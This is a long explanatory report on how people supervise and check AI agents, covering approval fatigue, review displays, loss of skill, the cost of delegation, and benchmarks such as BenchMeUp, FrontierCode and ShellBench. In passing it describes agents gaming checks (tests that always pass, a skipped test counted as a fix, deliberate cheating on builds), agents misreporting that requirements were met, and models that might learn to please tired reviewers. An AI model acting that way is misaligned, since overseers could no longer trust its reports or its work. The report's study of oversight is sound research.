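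They had three other shortcuts, mostly for reviewing finished work. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work seems the most dangerous shortcut, because that is where developers are least able to check what it did.

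Agents produce more than anyone can read, so people have to choose what to look at, and Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard the shortcuts as laziness. The developers also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on throwaway demonstrations.

Watching an agent work, with the power to stop it, should catch what a plan leaves out. Only this one of the three methods can reveal an agent going in circles or drifting from the task through individually harmless steps. But the developers rarely did it. They mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they noticed a problem, correcting the agent midway often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

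Watching also requires enough time to step in. The shop's owner has time to stop a ten-minute merge, but not a deletion that takes a tenth of a second. Only a prompt before the deletion would help, and only if she read it. The agent's own text can also mislead a watcher, since an agent may confidently give a wrong reason for what it did.

These interviews are a year old, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so glancing at a short run and checking the result afterwards may already work less well.

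### Finding an error in an agent's record

Someone who stops watching an agent has to catch up by reading its record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

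In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

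The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These percentages are only a rough guide because the tasks differed between the summaries. The participants' explanations are more informative, as people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the steps much more clearly than the price.

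In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary record with a new display they had built around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgments correct with the new display and 35 with the ordinary record. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

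All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do every day. The researchers prepared the new display's notes by hand. Where the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark, which may have produced some of the false confidence. An automatic version would have the same problem whenever it relied on the agent's own account.

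More encouragingly, Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they had more information. Their display took its facts from an independent record of the agent's actions, which might explain the difference, though the tasks were also quite different.

### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Designers could in principle fix bad prompts and long records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is a deeper problem, because supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

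One argument is that people need to supervise an agent during a run because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and checking only the output misses some errors. The supervisor therefore has to follow the agent's plan and current state, and know the task well enough to recognize a mistake. But an agent produces material faster than a person can review it. When most decisions are routine, people switch to quick, automatic judgments, and they don't easily switch back. The agent also takes over the work that used to keep its supervisor in practice. As a result, when a rare, serious problem occurs, the supervisor has less attention and skill to deal with it.

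"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial processes by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, points out that an automated plant still needs an operator to step in when the automation fails. But operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill, and the better the automation works, the less practice they get.

The argument combines three effects that work differently. Approval fatigue can set in within an hour and presumably fades with rest. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, can affect alert, skilled people. Loss of skill would take much longer to develop and reverse.

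Researchers have measured something like the first two in people using agents. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible. The developers described similar behavior in interviews, but Passi coauthored both the interview study and this argument, so they are not fully independent.

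Most of the evidence for loss of skill comes from research on other technologies. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into aviation and other automation, and on newer studies of chatbots, including early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. The closest result for agents may be one that Salerno and colleagues cite, in which students using coding agents made better initial progress but understood the code less well. Those students were failing to build a skill, which is different from an expert losing one. Nobody seems to have followed experienced supervisors of agents for months to see whether they catch fewer errors.

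It is hard to say how well the older findings apply to agents. A programmer who supervises an agent still reads a lot of code, which may preserve some skills that a pilot watching an autopilot would lose. But pilots regularly practice in simulators, and most people who use agents have no equivalent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and trains its models on them, the models could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something observed in agents.

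The paper responds to three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they happen. It also argues that people may not adapt as fast as agents change, because newer models can be harder to monitor than older ones, so the job would keep getting more difficult.

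Another view is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations demand the same attention that heavy use of agents wears down, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long. In experiments, the new display for Magentic-UI made people more confident but not much more accurate, while the best display Hossain and colleagues tested cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Better tools seem likely to help a good deal, at least when the person is fresh, but neither experiment tested people after hours of supervision.

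The third view is that vigilant supervision will become unnecessary as developers align models better with what people want. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences can't correct for poor supervision if the same tired people supply the preferences. Better alignment would presumably reduce the need to watch for reckless actions, but not for wrong guesses about facts that only the user knows.

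In Anthropic's February data, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and newer users in about 5%, which is a further reason to doubt that people gradually stop paying attention. But the number of interruptions doesn't show what share of the errors people caught. If experienced users set harder tasks, they could interrupt more and still miss a larger share of errors. As an invented example, suppose every interruption responds to a real error, and the agent goes wrong in 20% of experienced users' turns and 8% of newer users' turns. Experienced users would then catch 45% of the errors and newer users about 63%. The data also cover months of use, while a skill might take years to fade.

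As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor notices, much as Anthropic once did with its testers. An employer that repeated this over a year with the same people could see whether their detection rate fell and whether regular work without AI prevented the decline. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

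### One person and several agents

Agents often take long enough that people start another one while they wait. OpenAI's researchers commonly run four or more at once at their busiest. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going and checks on them when needed.

Running several agents in parallel adds work that doesn't exist with a single agent. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who regularly run parallel coding sessions. They have to divide the work, decide what each session needs to know and keep track of which tasks depend on others. They also have to monitor every session and, after each interruption, work out again what the agent was doing.

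Time spent catching up on each job reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. If each agent works for *w* minutes and then needs *r* minutes of attention, one person can keep at most 1 + *w*/*r* agents busy. With 12 minutes of work and 3 minutes of attention, the limit is five agents. If remembering the details of each job takes another 3 minutes, the limit falls to three. In practice it would be lower still, because several agents can need attention at the same time.

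The kind of supervision determines what happens beyond that limit. An agent that must wait for approval sits idle, which wastes time but does no damage. But a supervisor who feels pressure to clear the queue may approve requests without reading them. An agent on auto-approve keeps working while its supervisor looks at something else. Someone who divides their attention evenly among four agents watches each one at most a quarter of the time, so a mistake may well go unnoticed until the agent has built more work on it.

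*ParallelPilot* also describes a tool of the same name for managing parallel sessions. People who tried it reported that they could plan better, recover their place more easily and comfortably supervise more sessions. These benefits are self-reported and may not be real, since the Magentic-UI participants also felt more confident with a display that barely improved their accuracy. A better test would plant errors in some of the sessions and count how many of those errors people found as the number of agents grew.

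The engineer in Anthropic's account makes an exception for work that affects other teams. When Claude Code reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he turns approval prompts back on and reads each review before it goes out.

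## Checking and repairing finished work

When the shop's agent reports that it has moved the records, there are four ways to check its work. The agent can run tests it wrote, a program someone else wrote can inspect the result, a second model can review the work, or a person can look at it. Each kind of check misses different errors. How much work is left for the person depends largely on what the other three checks can cover.

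### What each kind of check can miss

An agent's own tests take very little effort and catch many slips, such as a program that crashes on an empty field. But the agent writes them with the same understanding of the task that it used to do the work, which is why the shop agent's test passed despite the merged couples. Some tests also pass whatever the code does. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to find these by running the agent's tests on the original, broken program, where they should fail. This method doesn't detect tests that check for the wrong thing.

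A checking program written independently of the agent isn't affected by the agent's misunderstanding. One that looked up every name from the old database in the new one would have shown that sixty people were missing (some of them genuine duplicates). But such a program covers only what its author thought of. It can accept bad work if it tests too little, or reject good work if it tests for something too specific, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI found both the tests and the descriptions in coding benchmarks unreliable for this reason. Developers had written many of the tests to confirm one particular change, so another valid solution could fail them.

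A second model can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether code is readable, and find errors that people overlooked. During the preparation of Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an auditing agent found a security flaw in code from an established open-source project. But a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews, and it can't supply facts that neither has. An AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts later rejected.

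The owner knows things that nobody wrote down, so she can recognize when a merged record combines the records of a married couple. But she can't read 3,000 records, and people overlook errors even when judging the work is their only task. In the Magentic-UI study, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

### Work that runs only where the agent built it

An agent's report usually describes what happened in its own workspace, which may differ from where people will use the work. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) measured how often this difference matters. It presents a system that uses agents to build benchmarks for software tools from a written description. To build one test case for a bug-repair tool, for example, an agent has to find a real bug fix, reconstruct the program as it was before the fix, and write scripts that install the program and show the bug.

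After each stage, the system copied the agent's files into a fresh container, a clean and isolated software environment, and ran the scripts again. The agents produced 198 test cases. In 108 of them, at least one stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the fresh one. Of the 170 such failures, 82 occurred because the build relied on something left over from the agent's earlier work. Some agents do cheat on purpose, but this kind of failure can also happen by accident. An agent might install a missing library by hand, leave it out of the script, and then correctly observe that the program builds.

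The system sent each failure back to the agent, which corrected its files and tried again. Nobody had to read the agent's report or diagnose the problem. Mechanical checks reduce the need for people mainly because an agent can use them to repair its own work.

Bouzenia and Pradel also gave the same descriptions to OpenAI's Codex without their system. Both setups used the same fairly cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to build the test cases. The table totals the results across four kinds of software task. Each row counts only the test cases that also met the requirements in the rows above it.

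| Requirement | BenchMeUp | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 198 | 200 |
| Comes from a real source | 197 | 194 |
| Fits the written description | 188 | 161 |
| Isn't a duplicate | 188 | 121 |
| Has all the required files | 188 | 91 |
| Builds in a clean environment | 188 | 30 |
| Its commands run | 186 | 14 |
| Gives the expected result | 180 | 10 |

Codex delivered everything the researchers asked for, but 95% of it was unusable by these standards. BenchMeUp also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to plan the work and search for material, and it spent about eleven times as much per test case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But once a test case fitted the description, BenchMeUp lost none to duplicates, missing files or failed builds, all of which it checked automatically. Most of its remaining losses came from requirements that the agents had to interpret.

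Automatic checking also depends on the quality of the checks, and agents had written many of them. When Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 test cases by hand, they found six whose combined check could accept bad work. In one example, a submitted change could mark the relevant test as "skipped", and the check would count the bug as fixed because no test had failed. In two other test cases, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of copying the original. Running these cases in a clean environment couldn't reveal the error, because every command worked as intended.

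People also did a lot of work before the agents started. The descriptions averaged nearly 1,300 words, and the researchers revised some up to six times.

### Twelve hours of automatic feedback

The BenchMeUp agents mostly used feedback to get a build working. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, tests whether agents can use feedback to keep improving their work on much harder tasks for half a day or longer. Its 134 tasks include scientific modeling, large programming projects, optimization problems, machine-checked proofs, games and office work. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

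The agents could run unlimited tests or simulations in their own workspace. They could also submit their work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden cases or private criteria and returned a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The judge did some of what a client or senior colleague would do, and because the agents couldn't see the hidden cases, they couldn't simply fit their work to them.

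ByteDance ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task for 12 hours. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a curve of this form:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the ceiling that the score approaches, *t*mid is the time the score takes to reach half that ceiling, and *β* sets how abruptly the score rises. In an invented example with a ceiling of 60 points, a halfway time of three hours and a *β* of 1, the agent would have 30 points after three hours, 40 after six, 48 after twelve and about 53 after 24. It keeps improving without anyone's help, but the second twelve hours add only about 5 points.

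The curve fits the averages very well. ByteDance used only the first six and a half hours of results to predict the rest of the 12-hour results to within about one point. Progress on single tasks is far less regular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and sometimes setbacks, so the curve would be little help in deciding whether to stop a particular run. Across leading models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents learned from their environment roughly doubled every three months.

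*EdgeBench* also found that one continuous run did better than several independent restarts. Papailiopoulos and Zaharia got better results by clearing an agent's history, but their methods kept the files or the best result so far, which an independent restart discards. An agent probably benefits from keeping the work it has done, even when clearing its history also helps.

The curve doesn't establish that automatic feedback can replace a person's corrections in general. First, it records the best score so far, so it can never fall. A user who takes the latest version after 12 hours might get a worse one, unless something can identify the best. Second, it combines the benefit of feedback with the benefit of extra time, so it doesn't show how well the same agents would have done with 12 hours and no judge.

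The other reason is that people had supplied much of the correction in advance. For the office tasks, experts wrote scoring criteria and several rounds of feedback that imitate a client's comments. The shop's owner has no hidden judge for her customer records. To get one, she or someone who understood her business would first have to work out what a correct database looks like.

### Code that passes its tests

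Programming has more automatic checks than most kinds of work, so it is a good place to see what those checks miss. In open-source projects, developers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the program. They care both whether a change works and whether other people will be able to understand and modify it later.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. All the changes in the main comparison had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those by agents.

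Maintainers' judgments are also inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers accepted the agents' changes was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which those changes passed the tests.

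Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes had more serious faults: they passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, test results clearly improved, but the share of changes the maintainers would accept hardly rose, because many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

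METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit of agents. The agents had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date.

FrontierCode tests more recent models against similar standards. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests, some limit which parts of a program the agent may change, and others cover qualities such as readability, which a language model grades. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on.

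In one task from the first version, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

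Version 2.0 puts more weight on what a competent developer would infer. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. When Cognition released it in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The stricter criteria widened the gaps between models. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on the previous version, about ten points behind Opus 5.5, but 17.7% on the new one, about 28 points behind. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

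The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is probably higher than the average score of 49.1%, because a change that meets every essential requirement can still lose points for lesser faults. If acceptable changes earned 85% of the points on average, for example, a score of 49.1% would mean that about 58% were acceptable. Even then, someone would have a lot of code to correct, and would first have to find out which changes needed it. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards.

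### Work with no mechanical check

FrontierCode partly turns a maintainer's judgment into something a computer can apply. That is worth 40 hours of an expert's time for a benchmark that many companies will use, but rarely for a single change to a program. Suppose a check takes three hours to write and saves 25 minutes of review per task. By the eighth task, it has saved more time than it took to write. A company that migrates customer records for hundreds of shops should clearly write one, but the bicycle shop's owner, who will do this once, is better off looking through some of the records herself.

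Some work is easy to check almost from the start. A program can confirm a formal mathematical proof, and timing software shows whether it runs faster. A person still has to make sure that the proof is of the right statement, or that the faster software gives the same answers, but this is much less work than following every step. Checking other work takes judgment, for example to decide whether a report answers a client's real concern. A program can count the words and test the links in such a report, and a model can grade it against a list of criteria, but neither can settle whether the criteria were right for that client.

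Recent evaluations fit this distinction. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of the six lead its own index of AI capabilities. One organization's standard is limited evidence about office work in general, but these were the strongest public models of November 2026.

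Judgment may not always require a person. Models may become reliable judges of reports, and companies can collect examples of work that their clients liked. But someone has to establish that a model's verdicts agree with those of the people who will use the work, and until then those people can't safely stop reading the work themselves.

### When delegation saves time

Checking and repairing take human time, so an agent that finishes a task hasn't necessarily saved its user any. Delegation saves time on average if

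*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*f* < *h*

where *s* is the time a person spends specifying the task, *r* the time spent reviewing the result, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, *f* the time needed to repair a failure, and *h* the time the task would take by hand. The agent's own running time doesn't count if the person can do something else meanwhile.

Suppose a task would take a person three hours (180 minutes) by hand. With an agent, the person spends 15 minutes writing instructions, 30 minutes reviewing the result and, if the agent fails, 120 minutes repairing it. OpenAI's October figure for unassisted success on tasks of two to four hours is 46%, which implies a 54% chance of failure. The expected time is then 15 + 30 + 0.54 × 120, or about 110 minutes. Delegating saves about 70 minutes on average, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

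The result depends heavily on the other numbers. All the times in this table are invented, and each row changes only what it mentions.

| Case | Expected human time | Compared with 180 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 110 minutes | Saves 70 |
| A program does most of the checking, so review takes 5 minutes | 85 minutes | Saves 95 |
| A failed attempt is useless, so repair takes 180 minutes | 142 minutes | Saves 38 |
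| Review takes 90 minutes | 170 minutes | Saves 10 |
| Review misses 40% of failures, each costing 10 hours later | 213 minutes | Loses 33 |

The original example assumes that even a failed attempt is useful, since repairing it takes an hour less than starting from scratch. If that were always true, delegation would save a little time even with an agent that never succeeded. If a failed attempt is useless, delegation saves time only when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. OpenAI's rate in March was 23%, so under that assumption, delegating the same task would have wasted a few minutes then and saved more than half an hour in October.

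The last row needs a longer formula, because the reviewer doesn't find every failure. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of them and each missed failure costs *m*, the expected cost is

*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)(*df* + (1 − *d*)*m*)

Here *d* is 0.6 and *m* is 600 minutes. Reviewing faster can add to the lost time. If a five-minute glance caught only 20% of the failures, the expected time would rise to about 292 minutes. For a fair comparison, *h* should also include the time later lost to mistakes that people make when they do the work by hand.

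The original example may also be too pessimistic, because OpenAI's 46% excludes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, and some of those probably needed only a short answer. If half of the remaining 54% of tasks took 10 minutes to fix and the other half took 120, the expected time would fall from 110 minutes to about 80.

### Measured savings

Very few studies have measured all of these times. The best-known attempt is METR's trial from the first half of 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did their tasks with or without AI tools, chosen at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools in the trial were much weaker than today's agents.

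METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval was from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

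Both estimates probably understate the savings. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR (2026) therefore treats the data as only very weak evidence of how much the savings have grown.

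Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids much of this problem by counting only active human time and giving everyone an AI model. In this small pilot, METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves over working by hand. The task was also very easy to check, since participants only had to time the program. The gain could well be smaller where people have to read and judge the result.

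Company data suggest that review can use up much of the time agents save. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. It covered 718 firms, using data up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

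Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often, so both *r* and *f* in the formula rose. The person who delegates a task often doesn't do this extra work, because a colleague reviews the result. A developer could truthfully report that an agent saved them an hour even though it added an hour and a half to the reviewer's work.

Chen and Stratton looked for signs that firms were finishing the same number of tasks but making each one bigger, and found none. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly, and a firm that had used agents for only a few months may not yet have reorganized its reviewing. Until it does, receiving 23% more changes that each take, say, 10% longer to review would raise its reviewers' total workload by about 35%.

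## How reliably agents finish realistic tasks alone

Whether delegation saves time depends heavily on how likely the agent is to succeed. Benchmarks estimate this by giving agents tasks to do alone and grading the results. A single success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that passes 60% of its attempts may be reliable on most tasks and nearly always fail the rest, or it may be unpredictable on all of them.

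### Three ways to count success

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent has a chance *p* of completing a particular task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

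A benchmark averages these values over all its tasks.

The bicycle shop's owner will move her customer records once, so pass@1 is the closest measure of her chances. If she could run the migration on three copies and recognize a good result, pass@3 would be a better guide. Pass^k matters for repeated work. An agent that sends repair reminders every evening and gets them right 95% of the time has only about a 21% chance of completing a 30-day month without a mistake.

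Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other measures. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while another always completes the same six and fails the other four. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but the first has a pass@3 of about 94% and a pass^3 of about 22%, while the second scores 60% on both. Most people would rather work with the second agent, because they could learn which six tasks to give it.

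### How errors add up over a long task

The earlier figure of a 37% chance of success on a hundred-step job comes from the same multiplication, with each step succeeding 99% of the time (0.99^100). It holds only if errors are independent and the agent never fixes one, and usually neither is true of real agents.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the brand, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and recovered by searching by product name. If an agent made errors on 1% of its steps but fixed four out of five of them in this way, only 0.2%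 of its steps would leave lasting damage, and it would finish a 100-step task about 82% of the time.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent does 100-step tasks, making no errors in nine out of ten and getting 10% of the steps wrong in the tenth. It gets 99% of all steps right and finishes about 90% of the tasks, because nearly all its errors fall in tasks that other errors would have made it fail anyway.

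Counting steps is also a poor way to describe some failures. A customer in the same study asked about graphics cards and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." She was explaining how to find her account, but GPT-5 took it as an instruction to change the name on it. An agent that misreads a request like this can carry out every later step correctly and still fail the task. Ritchie and colleagues found that weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, while stronger models mostly failed at keeping track of context and making common-sense inferences. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2 in December 2025, failed about 40% of the tasks.

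### A hundred everyday tasks

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *ShellBench*, by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026). They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity and had a model describe a typical scenario for each of the larger groups. Developers turned these scenarios into 100 tasks, such as planning a trip, checking a bill or answering a clinic's email. Four people besides the developer reviewed each task.

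The median request is 43 words long, but most tasks come with well over a hundred files, including emails, receipts, calendar exports and outdated web pages. Some include phishing emails. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against lists of criteria, and programs check the other ten. The criteria cover whether the work is correct and whether the agent avoided harmful or prohibited steps. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

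Koc and colleagues tested 94 of the 95 possible combinations of 19 models and five harnesses between November 7 and December 2, 2026. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Of the 84,600 attempts, 42.9% passed.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Lowest to highest harness | Average pass^3 | Attempts that failed a safety criterion |
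|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 55.4% to 65.3% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 60.0% to 65.3% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 53.2% to 64.7% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 56.6% to 60.6% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 45.1% to 49.3% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 15.1% to 21.3% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

The top three models are too close to rank with confidence. They differ much more in price. An attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the five best models, the harness mattered about as much as the model. Averages over effort settings also understate what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest, and reached 70% at the highest setting in a harness called Pi.

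The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five. It came third, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. Archived logs reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations. Checking the other 15 would require the final list of accepted runs, which is missing from the archive.

### Choosing a restaurant

One ShellBench task shows how a benchmark score can differ from most people's idea of success. In a workspace of 180 files, the user asks for a short text note recommending one dinner spot for Zainab after work. The note must also rule out the places that nearly fit and name "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

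A web page saved in May lists Marlowe Bistro as open until 22:00, but according to an email from that afternoon, it is closed for a private event. The table at Baan Thai is at a branch farther away than the one Zainab had in mind. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Zainab leaves Shoreditch at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. Kesar Kitchen already has a confirmed table for four at 19:15, has noted both allergies and accepts a voucher that keeps the bill near the group's usual spending.

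Of the 846 attempts at this task, 828 chose the right restaurant, Kesar Kitchen. Only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name all five required sources: the group chat, Zainab's calendar, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The success rate was therefore 98% for choosing the right restaurant, 87% for meeting every criterion except naming sources, and 26% for meeting every criterion.

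The lowest figure seems too strict for someone who just wants a dinner recommendation. The request was for exact files, but it didn't specify how many count as "decisive". A note that named the calendar, the bills and the booking confirmation could be convincing and still fail, even though it would give someone most of what they needed to check the recommendation.

In other tasks, leaving out a source matters more. If an agent recommends paying a freight invoice, an accountant needs to know which of several conflicting records it relied on. ShellBench has criteria about naming sources in 77 of its 100 tasks, so its overall scores partly measure how well agents report their work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of the failures in ShellBench's November version involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected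 it. Such omissions are probably easier to fix than an inability to find the answer.

Under all-or-nothing grading, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so an agent can do good work and still get a mediocre score, even when none of the criteria are disputed. A typical task has seven or eight criteria. An agent that independently met each of eight criteria 94% of the time would pass about 61% of its attempts, which is close to the best models' averages.

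But more lenient grading would miss some serious faults. Among the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, compared with 17.1% of all attempts. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong total or an early release of charges. In another, 76% failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school, though an agent could fail that criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that such counts don't measure real harm.

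The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, is one of the models near the top of the table, and it also makes mistakes. When people judged 278 of the same decisions, they agreed with it about 90% of the time. They confirmed 186 of the 198 criteria it had marked as passed, but only 64 of the 80 it had marked as failed. They confirmed 10 of the 17 safety failures it had recorded, so the published rates of safety failures may be too high. The effect on overall scores is harder to judge, because Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts.

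### What repeated attempts show

ShellBench ran each agent on every task three times under the same settings, so its results can distinguish tasks an agent completes reliably from those where the result varies. This table compares the measured rates with the rates expected if every task were equally difficult and every attempt independent.

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
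| GPT-6 Astra, measured | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Same 62.5% chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| All agents, measured | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| Same 42.9% chance on every task | 42.9% | 81.4% | 7.9% |

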